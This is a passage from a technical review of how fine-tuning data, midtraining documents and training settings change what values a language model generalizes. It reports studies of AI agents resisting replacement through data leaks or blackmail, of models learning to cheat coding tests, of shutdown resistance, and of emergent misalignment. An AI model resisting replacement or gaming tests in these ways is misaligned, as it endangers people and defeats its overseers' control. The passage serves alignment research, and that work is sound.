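In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence may affect without human approval. Attacks now move faster than staff can approve a response, but an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. The assistant declines to choose a number, explaining that it doesn't know the grid well enough and that operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators should make a decision with such consequences. It then suggests ways to speed up approvals. Its reasons for respecting human oversight would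 also apply to an AI system facing its own replacement, even though nothing in the conversation resembles blackmail.

The researchers produced the advice data in six steps:

1. They divided Claude's constitution into sections.
2. For each section, they generated situations in which a user wants help with a difficult problem where a fair amount is at stake.
3. Claude drafted the prompt.
4. Claude reviewed the draft and improved it, for instance by removing background that a real user would leave out.
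5. Claude wrote a first answer, with a system prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

Leaving out the fourth step raised misbehaviour from about 1% to 2%, which is within the margin of error. Leaving out the sixth step, the rewriting, raised it to 19%, so training on the first answers had hardly any effect, even though Claude had written them with the constitution in mind. The rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways at once, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of stating the reasons either.

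A developer with fifty examples can do the sixth step by hand, comparing each answer with a written account of the value and rewriting whatever doesn't follow from it. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026), based on work with Gemini 3 Flash, similarly recommends that teams on a budget save their strongest model for criticising and rewriting answers, because even a bad answer rewritten by that model can be better than one it writes in a single attempt.

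### Changing only the reason

A cleaner test would keep the recommendation the same and change only the reason for it. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, come close to this with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. They trained it on answers to everyday questions that involve animals, on topics such as food, clothing and pest control. In one version, the answers gave the animals' suffering as the reason for the advice. In another, the answers made the same practical recommendations but gave ordinary reasons that didn't mention suffering.

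On 200 new prompts, the model trained on the first version showed more concern for animals than the model trained on the second. It didn't bring up animals where they were irrelevant. For example, it gave a normal technical answer when asked to set up automated testing for a software project. The recommendations were the same in both versions, so the stated reasons probably caused the difference.

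A simpler experiment with Qwen3-4B shows how much a single sentence can do, and also why its effect is hard to interpret. De la Fuente and Conmy wanted the model to put every final answer in a box, but trained it only on mathematics problems. They then counted how often it boxed its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas:

| Training answers | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
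|---|---|
| Boxed answers only | 10.3% |
| With "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| With a neutral sentence about the question being one of a larger set | 62.5% |

The added sentence states a general policy, so it's only a minimal kind of reason. The effect remained when the researchers moved the sentence to different places in the answer, and also when they left the boxed answer out of the loss. This suggests that the model isn't just writing the sentence first and then doing what it says.

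They can't explain the result for the neutral sentence. Other filler sentences produced rates between 21.5% and 62.5%, so the policy statement had an effect of its own. But part of the 94.5% may be unrelated to the statement's meaning. A developer who adds reasons and sees a value spread further should therefore also train a comparison model on answers with irrelevant sentences of similar length.

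The effect also depends on which model writes the reasons. In the animal experiment, rewrites by GPT-4.1 taught the small model the trait more strongly than its own rewrites did, but they reduced its score on difficult science questions more.

### Reasons in documents

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, put the reasons in documents. A model spec, or constitution, is a text in which a developer describes how a model should behave. Midtraining is a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model still learns from ordinary documents. The method has four steps:

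1. The developer writes a spec that states the intended values and explains them.
2. A language model writes a large and varied collection of documents that discuss the spec.
3. The developer trains the model on these documents in the same way as in pretraining.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on example conversations that show the intended behaviour.

In the online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explains that training on the documents normally comes before any chat training. The model therefore learns what Llama is like before it learns that it is itself an assistant called Llama.

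In a demonstration of the method, the example conversations express preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone could have these preferences because they value affordable, easy-to-get things, because they like things associated with America, or because of taste alone. The examples don't distinguish between these reasons.

Li, Wichers and colleagues wrote two specs, one attributing the cheese preferences to affordability and the other to pro-American values. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec and then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. The released *Model Spec Midtraining* documents for the pro-American version include a survey of Llama's food preferences and a review of a Californian Monterey Jack, supposedly written by Llama.

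The two models generalized differently. The one trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper and more accessible options in art, transport and fashion, while the one trained on the pro-American documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. As a control, the researchers trained models on the documents and general instructions but not the cheese conversations. These models showed the intended values less strongly, so the full effect depended on combining the documents with the examples.

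### A repeat with six models

That control is important because documents full of praise for American cheese could make a model more pro-American by themselves. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models and measured how much the combination adds. If T is the strength of a value in the model's answers, the quantity they calculated is

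[T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese)] − [T(documents, no cheese) − T(no documents, no cheese)].

The first bracket is the effect of the documents in models trained on the cheese conversations, and the second is their effect in models not trained on those conversations. A positive difference means the documents changed what the model learned from the examples.

| Model | Affordability | Pro-American values |
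|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | **+0.160** |
| Gemma | **+0.115** | +0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | **+0.092** |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | **+0.199** | +0.010 |
| Granite | **+0.084** | **+0.062** |

The six results in bold are clearly above zero, and Gemma's +0.043 is marginally so. The other five could be due to chance. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Baines and colleagues didn't have all of the original data and scoring code. The effect seems real, but it is unreliable in small models. The model with the largest effect for one value showed no clear effect for the other.

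### From conversations to actions

Li, Wichers and colleagues also tested the method on agentic misalignment. The model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The spec explains why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single exchanges, without tools or emails, in which the assistant answers in line with the spec. These experiments started from finished chat models to test whether the method could help models already in use.

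| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents and examples | 5% | 7% |

The figures are average rates of harmful behaviour. In the second row, the examples include the model's step-by-step reasoning before each answer, so they already contain reasons. When Baines and colleagues retested the released models, adding documents to the examples lowered the rate sharply for Qwen2.5, from 47.9% to 3.3%, but only modestly for Qwen3, from 14.0% to 10.7%.

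Li, Wichers and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. The documents helped at every size. With them, Qwen2.5 needed about one fortieth as many examples to do as well as it did without them. On Qwen3, examples with written reasoning eventually did as well as the documents, and both approaches nearly eliminated the behaviour.

### Rules, reasons and more rules

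If documents can teach a model why to behave a certain way, developers need to know what to put in them. Li, Wichers and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first stated only the rules. The second added the values and motives behind each rule. The third split each rule into many narrower rules and was as long as the second. The amount of training data was the same for all three.

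Both longer specs led to less harmful behaviour than the bare rules. They also made the models less likely to reinterpret a safety rule to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with detailed rules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Reasons were better at preventing this misreading, but the detailed rules helped too, so the comparison doesn't support replacing specific guidance with general principles.

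Google DeepMind's first attempts used a short list of traits, and the resulting documents forced those traits into situations where they didn't belong. The version that worked best also explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them, though the team didn't test the effect of this explanation separately. They suspect that if almost every document describes a situation that calls for a trait, the model learns to show the trait everywhere. Fifty examples that all call for candour could have the same effect.

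### Documents about other AI systems

Documents can also affect a model without explaining any particular set of examples. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text. For one model, they added synthetic documents, making up about 1% of the data, that showed an AI system behaving well when faced with a high-stakes choice and that also gave the reasons it rejected the alternative.

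The test questions offered two actions, one of them harmful but useful to the AI system. The added documents reduced harmful choices from 45% to 9% on questions whose situations they covered, and from 40% to 6% on questions they didn't cover. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data, without adding anything, left harmful choices at 31% on the first set of questions. After later chat training, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with the added documents still chose the harmful action only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training worked almost as well as adding them throughout.

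In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), Korbak and colleagues tested documents from this collection on a larger model similar to o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, a second on 230,000 about AI systems that misbehave, and a third on neither. They then gave all three the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

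On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. On most tests in ordinary conversation, whether the documents described good or bad behaviour made little difference, and both copies with documents did at least as well as the copy without them. On tasks where the model acts on its own, the three copies' averages didn't differ significantly.

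This is a serious reason not to rely on multiple-choice questions that resemble the documents. It doesn't refute model spec midtraining, because OpenAI used fictional scenarios rather than documents that explain a spec. The experiment also deliberately left out safety training, so no later examples could work together with the documents. The researchers also say that 340 million tokens may not have been enough.

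Kutasov and colleagues had better results with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in their tests. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour and so reinforced the documents' message, while the later training in OpenAI's experiment was about other things. This difference probably explains part of the disagreement, though the documents and models also differed.

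### When the examples disagree with the documents

Baines and colleagues tested how well the effect of documents withstands conflicting examples. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk either follows a charter, which considers things like skill and how many voyages each crew has had, or chooses the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about one kind of clerk or the other. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both policies choose the same crew.

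On new cases where the policies disagree, the model with charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model with profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. As in the cheese experiment, the documents determined which policy the model learned from the ambiguous examples. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured the opposite policy. After this change, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

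The earlier Bayesian calculation makes this less surprising, because only the 164 clear examples gave evidence for one policy over the other. The charter model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

Conflicting examples also weakened the documents' effect in a repeat of the agentic experiment. With 2% conflicting examples, harmful behaviour rose from 6% to 31% in a Qwen2.5 model first trained on the documents. The documents still gave some protection, since harmful behaviour reached 65% in a model trained without the documents.

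Documents also cannot fully replace examples. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Adding charter documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and a smaller Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. The improvement was smaller when the documents described these two clauses without worked cases.

### Reasons that contradict what a model has learned

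Some explanations may be harder to teach than others. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that present cheating on flawed coding tests as an acceptable way to help developers find weaknesses. The model came to approve of such cheating and defended it in debate. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach it to cheat. They expected its approval of cheating to keep it from becoming misaligned in other ways.

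The model with the documents became more misaligned than the one without them. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. An inoculation prompt with much the same message did prevent the misalignment from spreading when the researchers used it during reinforcement learning.

Another set of documents said that models that cheat on tests tend to judge actions by their consequences, an association the original model didn't have. After learning to cheat, the model gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny therefore suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than replace an old one. They tested only one model and one set of coding problems, and the two sets of documents also differed in other ways.

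*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* supports the idea that documents can establish a new meaning. Its documents explained that AI systems give unsafe answers only in a context marked by an invented token. The researchers then fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model on risky advice marked with that token. When they tested it without the token, the rate of misaligned behaviour on other subjects was 17%, compared with 41% for a model trained with the same prompts but no documents. The result didn't hold reliably in models with 30 or 550 billion parameters, and ordinary inoculation prompting limited the broad misalignment about as well without documents.

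Later training can also weaken what a model has learned from documents and examples. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), the advantage from documents disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction training. De la Fuente and Conmy continued training the Qwen3 models from the agentic experiment on harmless, unrelated conversations. At its worst point, the model trained only on examples had lost 88% of its improvement, while the one also trained on documents had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run.

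### From millions of tokens to fifty replies

Fifty replies of 300 tokens each come to 15,000 tokens. The advice data for Claude were 200 times as large, and the documents in the agentic experiment about 2,700 times. A developer therefore can't tell from these experiments how much reasons in fifty replies would change the disposition a model infers. Still, it is sensible to include reasons, because they mattered in the animal experiment, where the recommendations were held fixed, and adding them takes very little effort.

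Documents are less practical at this scale. A company that can only fine-tune a finished chat model is past the stage when they are usually used. Google DeepMind often saw severe losses of ability in its midtraining experiments, and it thinks starting from a finished model may have made them worse. Its models learned from the documents to list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

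The closest evidence on small sets of examples suggests that training on them can make a model less likely to follow rules they leave out. Baines and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on documents about an invented programming language, then on examples that used only half of the language's special rules. The model followed the other rules 74.6% of the time before training on the examples, 67.8% after training on 256 and 49.6% after training on 1,024. It may have learned from the absence of those rules that it didn't need to follow them.

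This suggests including cases among the fifty replies where the same reason leads to a different action. For example, if the assistant recommends therapy out of concern for the user, it should also include a reply to the user who already has a good therapist, helping him write the letter to his brother and explaining why. Two such replies would make up 4% of the set, twice the share that reversed the charter model's choices, but nobody has shown whether the share or the absolute number of clear examples matters. The wording of the reasons should also vary. If every reply contains the same sentence about caring for the user, the model may learn to repeat the sentence without becoming more concerned for the user.

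## Setting the number of examples, the mixture and the training

A developer who has written fifty replies still has to decide whether fifty is enough, whether to mix them with other data, and how to train on them. These choices can change how broadly the model generalizes a disposition, even if the text of the replies stays the same.

### Set sizes in the main experiments

Published sets range from five examples in a prompt to several thousand in fine-tuning. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used sets of about 150 examples, close to the scale a developer would work at. They searched automatically for ordinary-looking sets that change a model's behaviour on an unrelated subject, and found 6,575 such sets, covering eight behaviours such as resisting shutdown. The table compares their work with experiments described earlier.

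| Examples | Study | Use | Breadth of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Graham and colleagues | Prompt | Left-leaning economics answers shifted ten other subjects by +0.15 on average, right-leaning ones by −0.01 |
| 8 | Liu, Wang and colleagues | Prompt | Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 27 to 30 points more misaligned replies to unrelated questions than with documents; several other models showed no gap |
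| About 5, 20 or 40 | Ashkinaze and colleagues | Prompt | Models followed the value in about 30% of cases at every size |
| 50 | Graham and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Office-policy answers shifted ten other subjects by +0.15 on average |
| 80 | Solaiman and Dennison | Fine-tuning | Ratings improved in all eight categories tested |
| 98 or 99 | Terry | Fine-tuning | Opposite sets of sports teams changed political answers in similar ways |
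| About 150 | Ye and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Each set increased one of eight behaviours outside its subject |
| 200 | Graham and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Economics answers shifted ten other subjects by −0.19 or +0.17 on average |
| 600, plus 600 ordinary | Chua, Betley and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Twenty attitudes appeared in 31.5% of answers on average |
| 5,400 | Schreiber and Goldstein | Fine-tuning | Two of 12 open models became broadly misaligned in both runs |
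| 6,000 | Betley and colleagues | Fine-tuning | GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of selected questions and 6% of questions fixed in advance |

The rows show that fifty examples can produce a broad shift and that thousands can fail to. They don't show how an effect grows with the number of examples, because they differ in model, trait and test. For the row with 150 examples, Ye and colleagues were searching for sets that have a side effect, so their collection doesn't show that a typical set of that size has one. A set could also qualify if the model trained on it showed the behaviour in only three answers, as long as the rate was clearly above the original model's.

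Researchers often choose large training sets on purpose. The benchmark *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 49 published training sets from this field but requires at least 4,000 examples for its own experiments, so that a weak result is less likely to come from too little data. This is sensible for comparing models, but it means that much of the literature provides little evidence about the effect of training on only fifty examples.

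### Why a small set can be a large intervention

The number of times that training changes the weights is

updates = examples × passes ÷ batch size,

where the batch size is the number of examples that the training averages over before each change. The results can be surprising:

| Training | Examples | Passes | Batch size | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PALMS, largest GPT-3 | 80 | 2 | 4 | 40 |
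| Economics answers, GPT-4.1 | 200 | 4 | 1 | 800 |
| Economics answers, Gemma-3 | 200 | 8 | 16 | About 100 |
| Insecure code, 12 open models | 5,400 | 1 | 128 | 43 |

Training on the 200 economics answers therefore updated GPT-4.1's weights almost 19 times as many times as training on 5,400 pieces of code updated the open models' weights. The number of updates is only a rough guide to how much a model has changed, because the learning rate sets the size of each update, and an update based on one example is noisier than one averaged over 128. But a developer shouldn't assume that a small training file will change a model only slightly.

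The economics answers had a weaker effect on Gemma-3 than on GPT-4.1, but the table shows that Gemma-3 also received about an eighth as many updates, so the models themselves may not account for the whole difference.

Graham and colleagues trained Gemma-3 on the same examples for four passes instead of eight and still got most of the shift. The judged shift shrank only from −0.039 to −0.035 for the right-leaning answers, and from +0.087 to +0.073 for the left-leaning ones. The right-leaning effect shrank more in the forced-choice test, from −0.179 to −0.124.

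A developer with 50 examples can test whether another 50 would help by training one model on each set size for the same number of updates. With a batch size of one, eight passes over 50 examples and four passes over 100 both give 400 updates. If the two models do equally well in held-out domains, the extra examples have added little. Giving both sets the same number of passes would confuse the effect of more varied examples with the effect of more training.

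### Stopping early

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment often results from training for too long. They saved about eight copies of each model during the 43 updates on insecure code. For each run that ended in misalignment, they looked for the last copy that did not score significantly worse than its counterpart trained on secure code, and measured how much of the insecure-coding skill it had already learned.

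Seven runs ended in misalignment, four of them from the two models that showed it consistently. The last safe copy had learned at least 90% of the skill in five of the seven runs, and 87% and 75% in the other two. DeepSeek-V3.1's last safe copy came at update 8 in both runs, with 93% of the skill learned in one and all of it in the other.

A copy can pass this test and still be slightly misaligned, because a small difference may not be statistically significant. Under hostile prompts, the early copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as badly as the model trained on secure code, but the early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained one. Stopping Qwen3-235B's training early seems to have left some misalignment that ordinary questions didn't reveal.

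The method did much less for bad medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task, and no copy learned 90% of the task while still giving safe answers. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that reckless advice to patients overlaps with test questions about harm, whereas insecure code is only distantly related to them. This difference helps reconcile their results with those of two studies that did not use code. Zhang and colleagues found no learning schedule that taught risky financial advice without also causing broad misalignment, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that longer training moved models along a fixed line between the narrow trait and its spread.

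Anchor examples for a value are more like the medical advice, because a reply to someone in distress openly expresses its disposition. The model may therefore learn the wanted and unwanted traits at the same time, leaving no good point to stop training with only the wanted ones.

A developer can also stop training too soon. In the code experiment, the models learned the narrow task first and generalized later. If candour also generalizes late, a developer who stops when the loss on the anchor examples levels off may get a model that is candid only about poems. It's safer to save several copies during training and test each one in held-out domains, for the wanted trait as well as the unwanted ones. The final check should use questions that weren't used to choose the copy, because the copy that does best on one test probably did so partly by luck.

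Commercial services don't always provide intermediate copies. For GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut the learning rate to 3% of the default, the only reduced rate they tried. The gap in alignment between the insecure and secure versions fell from 2.38 to 0.56 points on a ten-point scale, while the model kept 97.7% of the task performance.

Extra passes over ordinary data can also make a model more harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuning made all four models tested more harmful, and training past the first pass either increased the harmfulness further or left it unchanged.

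### Adapters and full fine-tuning

Most of these experiments train low-rank adapters instead of the whole model. *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-32B, using the same 6,000 pieces of insecure code. With rank-32 adapters, 3.4% of the instruction-trained model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Full fine-tuning produced 0.3%, no clear increase over the version trained on secure code. Both results held across four training runs with different random seeds.

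Within the adapters, a higher rank gave less misalignment:

| Adapter rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

The second column of percentages matters because models trained on code tend to answer everything in code, and those answers can't count as misaligned conversation. The decline appears in both columns, so a shortage of prose answers doesn't explain it.

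Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small low-rank adapter has too little room to build a separate solution for writing insecure code, so it uses a harmful persona the model already has. As evidence, they found that low-rank training moved the model's activations towards a direction associated with misaligned answers, while full fine-tuning moved them away. But full fine-tuning on secure code also moved them away, so that part of the result comes from the training method, not the insecure code.

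This isn't a general reason to prefer full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on 7,049 pieces of bad medical advice produced misaligned answers 22% of the time, compared with 1% for good medical advice. The pattern across ranks also didn't appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model, where misalignment from insecure code stayed at or below about 2%. In Gemma-3, doubling the rank from 32 to 64 strengthened the political shift, from −0.020 to −0.039 with the right-leaning answers and from +0.060 to +0.087 with the left-leaning ones.

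The subject of the training examples may explain the difference. A model can write insecure code without becoming hostile in conversation, so the extra capacity of a higher rank lets it keep the two separate. Economics answers state political views openly, so the extra capacity may only help the model learn those views. If so, a developer teaching a value shouldn't expect a higher rank to keep that value from spreading to other subjects.

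Interventions during training can also backfire. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the misaligned direction while fully fine-tuning it on bad medical advice, broad misalignment rose in all three seeds, from about 24% to about 50%. Nadaf had eliminated misalignment in another Qwen2.5 model by removing similar directions.

### Mixing in ordinary data

Developers often add ordinary examples to a narrow training set to limit unwanted generalization. Graham and colleagues tested this by combining their 200 economics answers with 200 neutral ones on programming, productivity and practical tasks. GPT-4.1 trained on the left-leaning mixture shifted about half as far as it did without the neutral answers (+0.10 instead of +0.20), but it still moved left on all ten other subjects. With the right-leaning mixture, the average shift was only −0.02, and the shift was clear on just two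 subjects, the environment and science.

They attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's existing lean to the left, since training that works against the model's tendencies loses more of its effect when diluted with other data. That is a plausible explanation, but it rests on two runs. If it holds more widely, it is a problem for developers, who often want to teach values the model doesn't already have. Mixing could weaken such a value while leaving in place an accidental trait that fits the model's existing tendencies.

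Mixing in neutral answers doubled the total to 1,600 updates but didn't reduce the amount of economics training, since the model still went through each economics answer four times. So the test shows the effect of adding other material, which may differ from the effect of using fewer economics answers.

Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in other data can hide a trait without removing it. They combined insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions and trained three to six models on each mixture. On the usual questions, even models trained on 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a piece of Python text, which resembles the training data, models trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

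The same thing happened with a set of recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Training on ordinary data afterwards, instead of alongside, didn't fully remove the misalignment. Models first trained on insecure code still gave misaligned answers to code-like prompts after training on 10,000 helpful examples.

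These results cast some doubt on the near-zero shift from the right-leaning mixture. None of the ten test subjects was economics, and the shift might return on questions worded like the training ones. Traits the developer wants could become conditional in the same way. If a developer mixes fifty replies to people in distress with a thousand ordinary instructions, the model may learn to show concern only when a message looks like one of the fifty. Including a few replies to users whose distress is incidental to their request, such as someone who mentions a recent funeral while asking for help with a spreadsheet, would make that condition harder to learn.

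Mixing also matters for interpreting research. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Julian Minder and colleagues argue that models trained only on a narrow set are a poor proxy for models given broad chat training. If every example shares a subject, a model can lower its loss by representing that subject constantly, even on unrelated text. The researchers tested this by restoring the affected part of the activations to its original state. Loss rose on the training data in all three models tested and fell on ordinary text in two of them, as expected from overfitting.

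They then added ordinary web text to 40,000 training documents about invented facts. One ordinary document for every ten substantially weakened the traces of the narrow subject. In Llama 3.2 1B, that proportion removed them almost entirely, but the model also learned the invented facts less well. The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while still letting the model learn the target.

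How far this criticism applies depends on how the developer trains its model. A company that fine-tunes a finished model on only fifty replies uses the same setup as the narrow experiments, so their results are relevant to it. A laboratory that adds the same fifty replies to a large and varied training run should expect a weaker effect that depends more on the prompt.

### When the answers differ in length

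Examples written to teach a value usually share other features too, such as a format or a typical length. Chance explains this only in very small sets. Suppose answers can differ in 100 independent yes-or-no features, each with even odds. The probability that n answers all agree on a given feature is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, so five answers would all agree on about six of the features, while twenty would almost never all agree on any. In a set of fifty, a feature common to every answer is therefore more likely to come from the writer's habits or from the value itself than from chance, and adding more answers by the same writer won't remove it.

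The length of an answer is easily tied to a value in this way. Careful financial advice has to explain the risks, so it is longer than "Put it all into this stock." Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *An Emergent Mirage*, when they trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. They had a risky answer to each of 6,000 questions and used GPT-4o to write a safe one.

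Training on risky advice made the model broadly misaligned, as expected. The rate of misaligned answers fell sharply after only about 40 safe examples, and in one version of the experiment the model stayed aligned even through another round of risky advice. A developer could easily have concluded from this that 40 good examples are enough to realign a model.

The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they repeated the training with answers of similar length, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could make a realigned model misaligned again. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

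The length of the safe answers could have produced the original result in at least two ways. Forty long answers provide more training than forty short ones because they contain more tokens. The model may also have started to write longer answers, which have more room for the warnings that a judge rewards. In both cases, the recovery would have depended partly on the length of the safe answers, not only on their being safe.

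*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses 4,100 training examples per set and selects the same questions for the harmful and harmless versions, so that only the answers differ. Pairing answers by question doesn't prevent them from differing in length, as they did in Rao and colleagues' paired sets.

To make a length-matched control, the developer counts the tokens in each pair of answers, rewrites one or both until the counts are close, and trains on the two sets with identical settings. If the difference between the models shrinks, length was responsible for some of it. Shortening safe advice may remove the warnings that made it safe, so it helps to make a second match by lengthening the risky answers with neutral detail. An effect that remains in both versions is unlikely to come from length.

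A developer with no opposite set can write each of the fifty replies at two lengths, then train one model on the short replies and another on the long ones. If only the model trained on long replies seems concerned for users, its apparent concern may be mostly a habit of writing longer replies.

The same approach works for other shared features. Li and colleagues changed how strongly a model became misaligned by altering only the format of the training examples. Length is the best feature to start with because a developer can measure it in seconds.

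### Running the same training again

Two runs with the same examples and settings can give different models, because the seed changes details such as the order of the examples. For insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein measured how much worse each model scored than its counterpart trained on secure code, on a ten-point scale:

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
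| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Running only the first seed would have shown misalignment in two of these five models, while running only the second would have shown it in all five. Results can also vary between seeds with ordinary training data. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a small Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed, after four passes over a general instruction set.

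Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 once on each set. They computed confidence intervals by resampling the test questions, so the intervals reflect variation from the choice of questions but not from repeating the training. The direction of the political effect is still fairly secure. Eight of their sets, on economics, business and music, have a deliberate left or right slant, and all eight moved the model the expected way on average, which would happen about once in 256 tries if the direction were random. The size of any one shift is less certain, especially a small one like the −0.05 from the balanced answers.

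If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of s, the difference between two sets, each trained n times, has a standard error of

s × √(2/n).

Suppose s is 0.05 on the political scale (an invented figure). With one run of each set, the standard error is about 0.07, which is larger than the balanced shift. Four runs of each set would halve the standard error. Asking a single trained model more questions wouldn't reduce this part of the error.

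Repeating the training takes little compute when the set is small. The 16 adapters that Graham and colleagues trained on Gemma-3 took about 1.3 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly five minutes each. A developer who wants to release one particular trained model only needs to test that model thoroughly. But the developer needs several runs to show that the fifty replies teach concern, and several runs of each version to show that one works better than another.

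Repeating fine-tuning from one starting model can't show how much the result depends on that model. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models that differed only in their initial weights and the order of their data. The models reached nearly the same pretraining loss. Yang and Park then fine-tuned them on a geometry problem about cities within two separate regions and tested them on problems that combined the regions. Accuracy on the combined problems ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although most of the models had learned the original problems well.

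The researchers fine-tuned seven of these models fourteen times each, and the fine-tuning seed made much difference only for models near the borderline between generalizing and not generalizing. The models are tiny and the task has nothing to do with values, so the figures won't carry over to a chat assistant. But the results are a good reason to repeat the held-out tests whenever a provider replaces the underlying model, even if the fifty replies and the training settings stay the same.

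## Forecasting the effect before training

Training several copies of a model on each draft of fifty replies, and testing them all, is slow, especially if the developer then has to rewrite the replies and start again. Researchers have therefore tried to forecast the effect before training. The least demanding method needs only a few prompts, while the most demanding needs the results of well over a hundred earlier training runs. All these methods check for particular traits or subjects, so the developer still needs a list of the dispositions that the examples fit.

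### Previewing the effect with a prompt

Graham and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with the original GPT-4.1 when it had five of the training examples in its prompt. A developer can use the same procedure as a preview:

1. Draw five training examples at random and put them in the system prompt, as examples of how the model has answered before.
2. Tell the model to keep the same style, perspective and values on every subject.
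3. Ask questions from held-out domains, and score the answers in the same way as the original model's.
4. Repeat this with four more random draws and average the results.

The preview shows a smaller effect without the instruction in the second step. Presenting the examples as earlier turns of a conversation makes little difference. Describing the disposition in words works less well than giving examples. When the researchers told the model it was an economist who emphasized efficient markets, it picked up the tone of the training answers more than their opinions.

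The table shows how far the preview and the actual fine-tuning moved GPT-4.1's answers on selected subjects. Negative numbers are shifts to the right.

| Subject | Right-leaning set, preview | Right-leaning set, fine-tuned | Left-leaning set, preview | Left-leaning set, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New economics questions | −0.21 | −0.26 | +0.17 | +0.24 |
| Criminal justice | +0.07 | −0.28 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
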